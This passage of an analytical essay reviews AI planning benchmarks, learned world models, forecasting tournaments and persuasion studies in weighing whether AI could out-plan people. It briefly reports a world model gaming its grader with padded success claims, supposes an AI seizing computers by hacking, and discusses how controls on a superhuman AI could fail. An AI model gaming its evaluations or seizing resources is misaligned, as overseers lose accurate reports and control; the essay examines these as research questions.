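A robot or a warehouse system may also have to work out the starting state from camera images. In *Plan-Bench* (unrelated to the 2023 PlanBench), Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 28 models on questions about images, including 230 that ask for plans such as a route or a way to rearrange objects. The best model, Qwen3.8-Max, answered 82% of the planning questions correctly, and GPT-5.6 Sol answered 73%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had matched the classical planners on written problems, answered only 44%. It also did poorly on questions about the layout of a scene, so much of its difficulty may have been in interpreting the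 images rather than in planning.

Performance also varied with the kind of planning. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, correctly answered 93% of the questions about planning within a limited capacity but only 10% of those about rearranging objects.

### Finding the steps along the way

In an open-ended task, the planner also lacks a full list of possible actions. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests this in a simulated retail business with 1,665 software tools and 327 tasks. The model can't see the full list of tools, so it has to search for them by describing the information it has, the information it needs, or both. To check a refund, for example, it might need an order number, which it can get only by finding another tool. Every task takes at least five tool calls. The data are invented, so the model can't answer from memory.

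Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the right answer in 77% of tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 63% and GPT-5.4 in 52%. The models that did better tended to search backwards from the goal more often, looking for a tool that would produce the information they needed. Two of the weakest models made more than 14 searches based on information they already had for every search based on information they needed. This is a correlation across only ten models, so it doesn't show that searching backwards caused the better results.

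In another version of the test, the researchers replaced some of the useful tools with faulty or misleading ones, always leaving at least one way to finish the task. GPT-5.4's success rate fell to about 30% when they left only one route, and to 11% when they left only the longest one. Tools that failed silently did more harm than tools that reported an error. A faulty refund tool, for instance, might give the status of a refund as "tuna". A model that used a bad value in its next step carried the error forward.

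When a model was about to stop with a wrong answer, the researchers told it to keep exploring, up to five times per task. Even so, most models improved by less than five percentage points.

In 72% of its failures in the ordinary version, GPT-5.4 made some progress, then took an unproductive step and made no further progress. In failed attempts by the four models analysed in detail, 78% of unproductive calls came after a useful tool had already appeared in the search results. The models tended to choose tools they had found recently, even when an earlier one would have helped more.

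These failures matter for the middle-strength claim, which assumes that the system will meet surprises and have to replan without help. The blocked version is harder than most office work, since the researchers removed the easy routes. But at the ordinary version's 77% success rate, a business would still have many mistakes to find.

### Working out what the problem is

A planner first has to work out what the situation requires. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tests this with mission analysis, an early step in American military planning. A staff reads the available documents and sets out the tasks, limits, risks and open questions before proposing a course of action.

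Planning experts wrote ten fictional crises and 1,257 requirements for grading analyses of them. Each crisis has ten to twelve documents that are incomplete and sometimes contradict each other. Twenty models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, each wrote analyses of up to 3,000 words. The best, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, met 62% of the requirements.

The models included 58% of the points that a single document stated outright, 49% of those that required combining several facts, and 33% of those that they had to infer. They were especially weak at identifying what information the commander would need and which decisions lay ahead.

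In one scenario, American forces have to protect civilians in Cuba. Claude Opus 5 listed the regime's weaknesses in one section and recommended publishing evidence of killings in another. It never explained how protecting civilians would weaken the regime, which was the connection the experts were looking for.

The analyses did not mention six in ten of the missed points at all, and fewer than 2% of the missed points involved an incorrect or unsupported statement. A reader would therefore find little that was obviously wrong. The requirements also included specific mistakes to avoid, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact, and the models made three to five of these in a typical analysis.

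The word limit accounts for some of the omissions. Without it, GPT-6 Astra's score rose by 0.08 on a scale where a perfect analysis scores 1. More reasoning made no consistent difference.

MA-Bench has no human baseline, so it is hard to say how good 62% is. A planning team takes a week or more to write one of these analyses, and the researchers spent their experts' time on the requirements instead. When four experts graded the same 190 items from the models' work, they split evenly on 26. With that much disagreement, a strong human team might also score well below 100%.

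MA-Bench also doesn't test whether a plan works. It checks how many of the experts' points a model includes, but a plan could work without a third of them or fail with nearly all of them. The crises are fictional, so nobody can test a plan by carrying it out. The claim of middle strength still lacks evidence of how a system's plan performs in practice, such as in a real warehouse with drivers and a deadline.

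## Where would the predictions come from?

To plan the work in a real warehouse, a system has to predict what will happen if it hires a cheaper haulier or sends the trucks out a day early. Nobody can write down all the rules for that, so the system has to learn them from data.

One objection to the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is that the training data don't exist. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human text, and chess programs can play millions of games against themselves and easily check who won. But there is no comparable record of real-world strategies and their results. Developers could try to create one by experiment, but experiments on firms and governments are slow, expensive and often impossible. They could also simulate the strategies, but a good simulation needs the same thing the system was supposed to learn, a world model that predicts the results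 of any proposed action.

The predictions could come partly from knowing what each action does, so a planner doesn't need records of whole strategies. Someone who knows what driving, loading and unloading each do can predict the result of "drive, load, drive, unload" without having seen that sequence. Twenty possible actions make about ten trillion ten-step plans, but in any one state there are only twenty effects to learn. If the description of the state includes everything that affects what happens next, a model of single steps is enough to predict the result of a plan of any length.

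The chance of an error grows with the number of steps, though. If each step's prediction has an independent 99% chance of being right, a ten-step prediction has about a 90% chance of being entirely right, and a hundred-step prediction about 37%. Replanning helps because the system can replace its predictions with observations as it goes. It helps less when an early mistake does serious damage or only shows up years later.

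### Text, short tasks and practice

Human text is the largest source of data. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) points out that it contains extensive descriptions of actions and their consequences, so a model that learns to predict text may also learn a lot about what actions do. But a plausible continuation of a story can still be a poor prediction of what would actually happen. Zhu warns that ordinary language training doesn't guarantee reliable predictions about unfamiliar actions or over long sequences of steps.

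Short tasks on computers provide a more direct record. For *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026), the developers of the Qwen language models collected more than ten million sequences of actions and results from seven kinds of digital environment, including command-line terminals, web browsers and Android phones. Some of what a model learned in one environment carried over to others. When the last stage of training used only terminal data, the model's score for predicting terminals rose from 32.8 to 47.0 out of 100, but its scores also rose for software engineering (from 52.0 to 63.5) and web search (from 20.2 to 32.0). This is evidence that a system doesn't need separate data for everything it might have to predict. However, all of these environments return text on a computer, so the result is weaker evidence that learning would carry over to something as different as a labour dispute.

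A system can also practise with real tools and learn from the results, which is easiest when they come back quickly. For example, *MLE-World* (2026) describes a model that predicts the output of a machine-learning experiment without running it, and each real experiment gives such a model another example to learn from. A thousand copies of a system can attempt a thousand one-day tasks and have the results tomorrow, but running more copies does not shorten the ten years it takes to get results from a ten-year plan. Few people would also let a system repeatedly try to take over the freight market so that it could learn from the attempts.

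The objection is therefore weak against the claim of middle strength, since tasks that take days or weeks leave plenty of records and allow some practice. It has more force against the strongest claim, because a system would have to build a ten-year strategy from what it knew about shorter tasks. Some of the effects that matter most, such as how rivals respond to a price cut, may not appear in those tasks.

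### Planning inside a learned world model

AlphaZero needed the exact rules of each game, but its successor MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, learned a substitute for them. MuZero turns a position into a list of numbers and learns to predict how the list changes after each move and how promising the new position is. It then searches a tree of moves as AlphaZero did, using these predictions in place of the rules. It only has to predict what matters for choosing a move, not what the board will look like. MuZero reached AlphaZero's level at chess, shogi and Go, and also learned to play Atari video games.

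So a system can search well without being given the rules. But MuZero learned its world model from a huge number of games, and the real game software determined what happened in each one.

Dreamer, a family of programs that began in 2019, learns more from each piece of experience. It learns a world model and then trains a policy on imagined sequences of events inside that model. The trained policy can choose an action immediately, without a search. The third version learned without any human examples to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft, which takes a long series of steps. However, the policy can only be as good as the world model allows. For example, if trucks never run out of fuel in the model, training won't teach the policy to refuel them.

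Robots can't play millions of games, but there is a lot of video of the physical world. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained a model at Meta on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding parts of each clip and having the model predict them. It predicts an abstract summary of the hidden parts instead of every pixel, so it can follow a moving object without predicting the position of each leaf in the background.

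Video shows what happens but usually not which action caused it. The researchers therefore trained a second model on less than 62 hours of video from robot arms, together with the arms' movements. That is about 16,000 hours of watching for every hour of acting. To plan, the system takes an image of the goal and looks for the actions that should bring the scene closest to it:

```
best actions = argmin distance(predicted state after H steps, goal state)
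```

The robot carries out the first action, looks again and replans. Robot arms in two laboratories picked up and moved objects this way, although the training data included nothing from either laboratory. This is good evidence that a system can learn most of its world model by watching. But people supplied the images of the goal and the stages along the way, and moving an object across a table is a short task.

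In 2026 the Qwen Team used a learned world model to train another AI system. The world model simulated a computer in about 4,000 settings, where the second system practised jobs such as sorting email and managing files. Practice raised its score from 65.4 to 69.7 on one test with real software and from 47.9 to 55.0 on another. When an ordinary Qwen model simulated the computer instead, the scores were 66.7 and 47.8, so the quality of the simulation mattered.

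The team also had the world model simulate a search engine and make the searches harder, for instance by returning incomplete results. A system trained on these simulated searches scored 50.3% on real searches, compared with 45.6% for one trained with a live search engine.

These results show that simulation can provide useful practice even when the world model is incomplete. But the model had learned from millions of real interactions, the improvements were modest, and the simulation got worse when the model had too little detail about the starting state.

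### How well do language models predict the effects of actions?

The Qwen Team also tested how well language models predict what a computer will do next. The test has 2,170 moments from real runs by AI systems. At each one, the model is given what has happened so far and the next action, and it predicts what the computer will return. GPT-5.2 grades the prediction against the real result for format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and completeness. When the model has enough information to work out a file's contents, its prediction has to match them exactly. Details that no model could work out from its input, such as the current time, only have to be plausible.

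| Model | Web search | Terminal | Software engineering | Average of all seven environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-AgentWorld (larger version) | 37.8 | 57.7 | 68.5 | 58.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.3 | 53.7 | 66.3 | 58.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29.3 | 57.5 | 64.6 | 57.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 35.1 | 59.2 | 64.1 | 56.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.2 | 52.5 | 59.1 | 54.6 |

The scores are grades out of 100, not percentages of correct predictions. Qwen's lead over GPT-5.4 is too small to mean much, especially on a test that Qwen's developers built. But two other judges ranked the models in nearly the same order, and all three found the models weakest on factual accuracy. Web search was the hardest environment because its results depend on facts about the web, which keeps changing. Models released after the test, such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, may do better.

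A planner can often manage with rough predictions. To choose between two routes, it only has to know which is faster. Predictions biased toward success are more worrying. While the Qwen Team was training its world model, the model began padding its predictions with statements that the operation had succeeded and every field was correct, because these raised its grades. A planner that relied on such a model would expect its plans to work whether or not they did. In response, the team used programs to check some of the predictions and tightened the judge's instructions.

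The current state also may not fit into a prompt. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) points out that a model then has to predict from a selection that may leave out something important. A prompt for planning freight might include a list of trucks and drivers but omit the note that one driver has resigned.

People are harder to predict than file systems, and a good model should reflect that uncertainty. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) gives examples from a simulated customer-service task in which a trained model considers several possible customer replies before predicting one.

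### Do better predictions make a better agent?

In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent acts better once it has learned to predict the results of its actions. They used a small language model and a text game about household tasks, such as heating an apple and putting it in the bin. They trained one copy of the model to predict what really happened after each action. They trained a second copy to predict results taken from other moments in the game, so it was learning wrong answers. They rewarded a third copy's predictions at random.

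| Training | Correct predictions | Tasks completed in one attempt | Tasks completed at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 11% | 56% |
| True results | 57% | 37% | 84% |
| Results from other moments | 27% | 35% | 83% |
| Random rewards | 53% | 30% | 87% |

Training on the wrong results made the model's predictions much worse but improved its play almost as much as training on the true ones. In a harder version, where the game didn't list the allowed actions, the copy trained on true results completed 9% of tasks in one attempt, while the other two completed 15% and 14%.

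All three kinds of training made the model compare more options and repeat itself less. The share of steps it spent stuck in loops fell from 25% without training to 2–3% afterwards. So when an agent does better after learning to predict, its predictions may explain little of the improvement.

The experiment doesn't show that prediction is useless for planning, because the model was small, dated from 2024, and didn't search through its predictions as MuZero does. A system that picks the plan with the best predicted outcome depends directly on its predictions, so errors in them would hurt its planning more.

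### Can an agent do without a world model?

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that reliably achieves a wide variety of goals with several steps must have a predictive model of its environment. Anyone who can observe how the agent responds to different goals can work out such a model from its choices alone. For agents like this, the proof rules out a 1991 proposal by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued that the world is its own best model and that a machine could react to what it sees without predicting anything.

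The theorem uses two numbers to describe an agent. The goal depth n is the largest number of sub-goals that the agent can handle in a row. "Reach Leeds, then load the package, then reach London" has a depth of 3. A goal can also offer alternatives, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer. The failure rate δ (delta) limits how far the agent can fall short of the best possible agent. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

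Now let p be the true probability that an action leads from one particular state to another, and let p̂ be the estimate worked out from the agent's choices. Then:

```
|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )
```

Suppose the main road is open 60% of the time, so p = 0.6, and the agent's failure rate δ is 0.1. At a goal depth of 2, the bound on the error in p is 0.73, which is too loose to be useful. It falls to 0.073 at a depth of 101 and 0.0073 at 10,001. Longer goals tighten the bound so much that even an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 must encode p to within 0.07 if it can handle a depth of 1,001.

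The proof works by offering the agent a series of bets. Suppose we ask it to do one of two things. It can sound the horn, then try the main road 100 times and get through at most k times. Or it can flash the lights, then try the road 100 times and get through more than k times. A good agent picks the more likely outcome. If k is 50, it flashes the lights, and if k is 70, it sounds the horn. It switches at about 60, so we can infer that the road is open about 60% of the time without looking inside the agent.

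The theorem applies only to goals with more than one step. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent's goal concerns only the next state, its choices need not reveal anything about these probabilities.

The researchers tested the method on agents in a small artificial world with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but they still recovered a fairly accurate model. Its average error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as the formula suggests.

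### What the theorem assumes

The original theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and fixed probabilities, and that the agent always sees the whole state. It also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. A truck that leaves for the wrong city can come back, but the assumption fails if a mistake can bankrupt the firm or kill the driver.

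*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the result to agents that see only part of the state and to agents that choose some actions at random. (The original theorem already allowed for chance in the environment.) The failure rate now has to be below ½, because otherwise an agent could meet the requirement by tossing a coin over each bet, without knowing anything. The bound is also looser, rising from 0.052 to 0.078 for the road example with a depth of 201 and δ = 0.1.

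The extension to partial observation is weaker than it sounds. The goals in the proof have no deadline, so after its first choice the agent can wander at random until it has tried the road often enough. It can also achieve a goal without knowing that it has. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if the agent had to hurry. If the goals concerned what the agent observes instead of the true state, an agent could do as well as possible without knowing the underlying world.

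The bound can also be too loose for rare events. Suppose an action has a one in a thousand chance of causing an accident. With a depth of 101 and a failure rate of 0.1, the bound allows an error of 0.0047, almost five times that probability. The agent could meet the theorem's requirements and still treat the accident as impossible.

The theorem shows only that an agent this reliable would have to encode a model of its environment. It doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan, since a policy can contain the information without the agent ever running a search. Nor does it show that anyone can build such an agent for the open world, where new laws and products keep changing the effects of actions. Richens and colleagues conclude that training one is at least as hard as learning how its environment works. The theorem therefore supports one premise of the missing-data objection, that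 learning a world model is unavoidable, but it doesn't address whether there is enough data to learn one.

### Predicting success and causing it

A system can learn the wrong thing even from plenty of data. Suppose a freight firm has records of 1,000 urgent deliveries. Drivers used method A for 100 deliveries and succeeded 60 times. They used method B for the other 900 and succeeded 270 times. A works 60% of the time and B 30%, but A accounts for 60 of the 330 successes, or 18%.

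A system that learns what successful deliveries look like will therefore choose B 82% of the time. It will succeed on about 35% of its deliveries, hardly better than the 33% in the records. If it always copies the most common successful method, it will always choose B and do worse than the drivers did. More records in the same proportions would not change this. The system has learned how often successful deliveries used each method, but a planner needs to know how likely each method is to succeed.

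This mistake is easy to make because planning as inference, a respectable approach to planning, starts from something very similar. The system assumes that it has succeeded and works out which actions probably led to that success. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) explains how to do this properly. The basic method first treats all actions as equally likely, regardless of how often people chose them in the past. In the freight example, that gives A a probability of 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.3), or 67%.

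A second correction keeps the system from counting on luck. Every successful trip on the main road took place when the road was open, so a system that assumes success will also assume an open road, even though the road is closed four days in ten. Levine solves this by keeping the probabilities of events in the world fixed and inferring only the actions.

Decision Transformer, a method from 2021, skips both corrections. It learns from records to predict the next action, given what has happened so far and the total reward the user wants. This can work well when results depend mostly on skill. But suppose one action always earns £50, while another earns £100 one time in a hundred and nothing otherwise. If the user asks for £100, the system takes the gamble, which earns £1 on average, because only that action ever earned £100 in the records.

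Calculating how often each action succeeded would fix the freight example if the comparison is fair. If drivers used A only on quiet days, its 60% success rate might be due to light traffic rather than to A itself. The dispatcher who read the traffic report before sending out a truck created the same problem, which is why the formula has a "do" in it.

*Shaking the Foundations* (Ortega et al., 2021) describes how a model that predicts sequences can draw unfounded conclusions from its own actions. Suppose the model learns from the dispatcher's records but can't see the traffic report. It predicts a dawn departure and orders one. That order becomes part of the history it predicts from, and in the records a dawn departure always meant a clear road. The model therefore becomes confident that the road is clear, though its only evidence is its own decision. To prevent this, it has to treat its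 actions as its own choices and not as evidence about the world.

Practice can correct some of these errors. Suppose the freight system makes new deliveries, learns from its successes and repeats the process. Because A succeeds twice as often as B, the odds of choosing A double in each round. After three rounds, the system chooses A 64% of the time, up from 18%. This is quick if each delivery takes a day, but three rounds of a ten-year strategy would take thirty years.

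## How far ahead can plans in the real world be predicted?

Even a system with plenty of data might be unable to predict the result of a ten-year plan, because some outcomes depend on details too small for anyone to measure. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022) that this limit would leave a superhuman AI with little advantage over people in long-term strategy.

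Barak and Edelman call a goal short-term if somebody can judge the result on its own merits, as with a bridge design, a piece of software or a game of chess. A long-term goal, such as maximising a company's value over the next decade, needs a strategy that nobody can assess with confidence in advance. They accept that AI will surpass people at many short-term tasks, and they assume for the sake of argument that somebody will build an AI with long-term goals. But that AI would have to compete against people who also have AI tools. They imagine two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI. If long-term outcomes are mostly unpredictable, the AI chief executive's extra intelligence makes little difference, and the human-led firm can keep up.

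If this argument is right, a machine might still be able to make a ten-year plan and carry it out, but it would not be much better at this than people with AI tools.

Barak and Edelman acknowledge in a footnote to their essay that chess is an awkward precedent. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a person and a chess program consistently beat programs playing alone. No major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero, presumably because the person no longer adds anything. They expect long-term strategy to be different because the real world is much less predictable than a chessboard.

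### Chaos

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If an error starts at size e and doubles every T days, then:

```
error after t days = e × 2^(t/T)
forecast horizon   = T × log2( largest tolerable error / e )
```

Suppose errors double every two days and a forecast stays useful until its error is 1,000 times what it was at the start. That takes about ten doublings, so the forecast is useful for about 20 days. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely adds only another 20 days, and a million times more precisely adds 40.

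A useful weather forecast for a whole year would need a starting error about 10⁵⁵ times smaller than the largest error acceptable in the forecast. To place a storm to within a kilometre, the starting error could be no more than 10⁻⁵² metres, far smaller than an atom (about 10⁻¹⁰ metres across), and no amount of intelligence would make such precision possible.

Many errors grow much more slowly than they do in chaotic systems. If a planner's estimate of a truck's speed is wrong by one mile an hour, its estimate of the truck's position gets worse by one mile every hour. Estimating the speed a thousand times more precisely would let the planner forecast the position a thousand times further ahead with the same accuracy. The strength of the argument therefore depends on whether errors in predicting firms and governments grow quickly, as they do for storms, or slowly, as they do for the truck.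 Barak and Edelman claim only that small differences at the start can matter a great deal later, not that firms and governments meet the formal definition of chaos.

Some long-range predictions also remain possible in chaotic systems. Next July in Leeds will almost certainly be warmer than January, even though nobody can forecast the weather there on a particular day that month.

One reply to Barak and Edelman is that the things a long-term planner cares about, such as money and technology, can often accumulate, unlike the weather. The temperature in Leeds always returns to its usual range, so today's temperature doesn't help predict next year's. But a firm that grows by 10% a year is 2.6 times its original size after ten years, while one that grows by 5% is 1.6 times its original size. The first firm can end up ahead without predicting the ups and downs along the way.

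Long-term plans can pay off, but people can also follow simple rules such as reinvesting profits. A machine would gain an advantage only if it found faster ways to grow that people with AI tools would miss.

### Acting instead of predicting

A planner can often make the future more predictable by controlling it. A bicycle without a rider soon falls over in a direction that is hard to predict, but a rider can keep it upright for hours with small corrections.

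Suppose again that an error doubles every two days, but now a controller removes three-quarters of it at the end of each two-day period. The error then halves every two days, so after 20 days it is about a thousandth of its original size. Without the corrections, it would be about a thousand times its original size. In practice, mistakes in measuring the error would keep it from shrinking that far. The controller has to act faster than the error grows, and it needs enough influence over whatever it is controlling. For example, a freight firm can reroute its trucks around a snowstorm even though it can't control the storm.

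A firm that replans also doesn't need a long forecast, provided it looks far enough ahead to avoid steps it can't undo, such as signing a ten-year lease on a depot in the wrong city.

A planner can also choose a plan that works in many different futures. Suppose a freight firm can buy 100 trucks or rent them by the month. If demand grows, buying earns £10 million and renting earns £3 million. If demand falls, buying bankrupts the firm and renting still earns £1 million. Let the goal proposition P be "this firm is still in business in ten years". If those are the only two possibilities, Pr(P | do(rent)) is 1, even if the planner can't predict at all which will happen. The tradeoff is that renting earns £7 million less than buying if demand grows.

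These replies show that a planner can achieve distant goals without long forecasts. They don't show that a machine would do this better than people, who can also make corrections and keep their options open. A machine might have an advantage if it noticed problems sooner or coordinated thousands of corrections at once, but people could use AI built for short-term tasks to do much of that.

A machine with a distant goal could also avoid long plans. If it were exceptionally good at hacking, for example, it might take control of as many computers as it could this week and decide later what to do with them. Barak and Edelman answer that people would have AI too, and could use it to secure their systems first. The disagreement is then about who would win a short contest between attackers and defenders, and chaos would have little effect on the outcome.

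### Are leaders unusually intelligent?

Barak and Edelman also looked for evidence in human careers. If processing information well were the key to long-term strategy, they argued, leaders would come from the top 0.1% on cognitive tests. They used data on Swedish men who had taken the army's entrance tests:

| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
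|---|---|---|---|
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |

The average chief executive of a large Swedish company had a higher test score than about 80% of men, and the average doctor scored higher than about 88%. So Swedish companies don't choose their leaders mainly by test scores, and people can become chief executives without an exceptional one.

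But the table can't show how much intelligence helps a leader once in the job. If boards choose chief executives partly for their ability and partly for their connections, the average chief executive would have only fairly high ability, even if every extra point of it raised profits. Among the chief executives in the table, those who run larger companies have higher scores and much higher pay, which suggests that ability may matter. The scores also cover only the human range, so they are weak evidence about a machine far outside it.

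The division of jobs into short-term and long-term is doubtful too. A reader of the essay pointed out in a comment that science also needs long-term plans. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, long before Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof.

### Predicting people's lives

A better test is to predict social outcomes years ahead. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, researchers tried to predict six outcomes for American 15-year-olds, including their school grades and whether their household had suffered material hardship. They could use everything that a study of more than 4,200 families had recorded from the children's birth to age nine. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) counts 160 submitted models, none of which predicted the outcomes well. The best were only modestly more accurate than a simple formula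 with four variables.

The six outcomes might have been unusually hard to predict, so Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues repeated the exercise with 484 outcomes in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (2026). They trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome and chose from more than 15,000 variables. Most outcomes were still hard to predict. Even for the most predictable ones, the complex models usually did little better than a very simple method.

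The data may be part of the problem. Cantrell and colleagues analyzed only 2,121 families and used standard methods available when they began. *Combining the Strengths of Dutch Survey and Register Data* (2024) lists small samples as one possible explanation for the Challenge's results, along with gaps in the science of child development and inherently unpredictable outcomes. The six-year gap also matters, according to *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), because the data can't include many of the things that happen to a family in that time. For *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023), researchers interviewed 73 people in 40 of the families to find out where the errors came from. They concluded that many life outcomes are likely to remain hard to predict even with large datasets and complex algorithms.

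A planner often needs to predict a total rather than what happens to one person, and totals can be much easier to predict. If each of 10,000 children has an independent 20% chance of being suspended from school, there is about a 95% chance that between 1,920 and 2,080 of them will be. A freight firm with thousands of customers benefits in the same way, although a recession could affect most of them at once. The firm can also keep collecting information over the years, while the competitors had to make one prediction six years in advance.

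### AI forecasters against the best people

In forecasting tournaments, people predict world events such as elections and oil prices, and those with the best records are known as superforecasters. A 2015 study, described in the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. This 240-day advantage suggests that errors about world events grow much more slowly than errors in weather forecasts, which become no better than chance after about 15 days.

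ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gives and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% for something that happens scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that the best language model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081. The institute projected that AI would match the superforecasters in late 2026.

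By July 2026, AI systems had probably matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting ability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models.

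The comparison has some weaknesses. The superforecasters last made predictions for it in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. Some questions also come from prediction markets, and entrants can see the current market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, found that no entrant, including the superforecasters, reliably beat that price. A forecaster could therefore do about as well as the best entrants on these questions by copying the market price.

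In September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting tournament with hundreds of entrants, for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth. The human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best, though. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, says tournament wins like these are closer to exhibition results than to strict tests. Metaculus has also compared teams of its professional forecasters with teams of the best bots. The professionals won all four comparisons listed in *AI forecasting in 2026*, but the last was in the second quarter of 2025. Metaculus (2026) projected in February that AI would overtake the professionals by mid-2027.

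Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have argued that human forecasters are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. So far, the best AI systems forecast about as well as the best people, which fits that prediction but would also be true if AI were passing human level as it continues to improve. Scores from the next few years should help show which explanation is right, at least for short-range forecasts.

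Long-range forecasts are harder to test. The questions in the Metaculus Cup cover only about four months. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks human judgement still has an advantage over AI in forecasts that span years, but competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to check.

Most tournament questions also ask what will happen, whereas a planner needs to know what a particular action would cause. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that the AI systems of about a year earlier did significantly worse on questions with an "if" in them. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute thought AI was still behind superforecasters on such questions. The institute is studying the problem using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

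### Persuasion

A planner that can't predict what people will decide may still be able to change their minds. Barak and Edelman doubted that extra intelligence would help much with persuasion, which they compared to trying to talk a dog out of a bone. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted more narrowly that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

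*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI against several groups of human persuaders. People in the UK rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. On average, ordinary people moved opinions 4.7 points more than a chat about something unrelated did, elite debaters 8.3 points more, and AI about 13 points more. The debaters included four world champions, helped choose the topics and could win up to £1,000.

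The AI's advantage seems to have come from writing more and faster. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Across the groups, persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

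In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to professional fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7p, and talking to AI raised it by about 21p.

These results are strong evidence against a ceiling on persuasion near human skill, at least in short text conversations with paid volunteers. They are weaker evidence about Narayanan and Kapoor's narrower prediction, because giving up part of a £1 bonus is a very small sacrifice. They are also consistent with Barak and Edelman's main argument, because the AI beat people who wrote their own messages, and a rival with the same AI could send messages just as quickly.

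The effects on opinion also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to too little to detect. They could not detect an effect on donations after about four and a half months. A ten-year plan that depended on public support would have to keep persuading people, probably while others argued against it.

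### Opponents who respond

A planner doesn't always have to predict how its opponents will respond. In chess, a winning plan includes an answer to every possible reply, so it works whichever one the opponent chooses.

An opponent can also make prediction impossible by acting at random. Suppose a truck carries valuables along one of two roads, and a thief can wait on only one of them. If the driver chooses by tossing a coin, the thief picks the right road half the time, however intelligent the thief is. With ten roads and a random choice, the thief succeeds one time in ten.

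This gives weaker players some protection against a much stronger one, but only if they have thought of all the stronger player's options. A clever thief might put a tracking device on the truck or bribe the driver. People trying to control a superhuman AI would face the same problem, since a defence that stops every move they have thought of can still fail against a new one.

Planning gets more complicated with several opponents who can also cooperate. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe. They negotiate in private, then reveal their moves at the same time, and nobody has to keep a promise. A player can't assume that everyone else will make the moves that hurt that player most, because winning usually takes allies.

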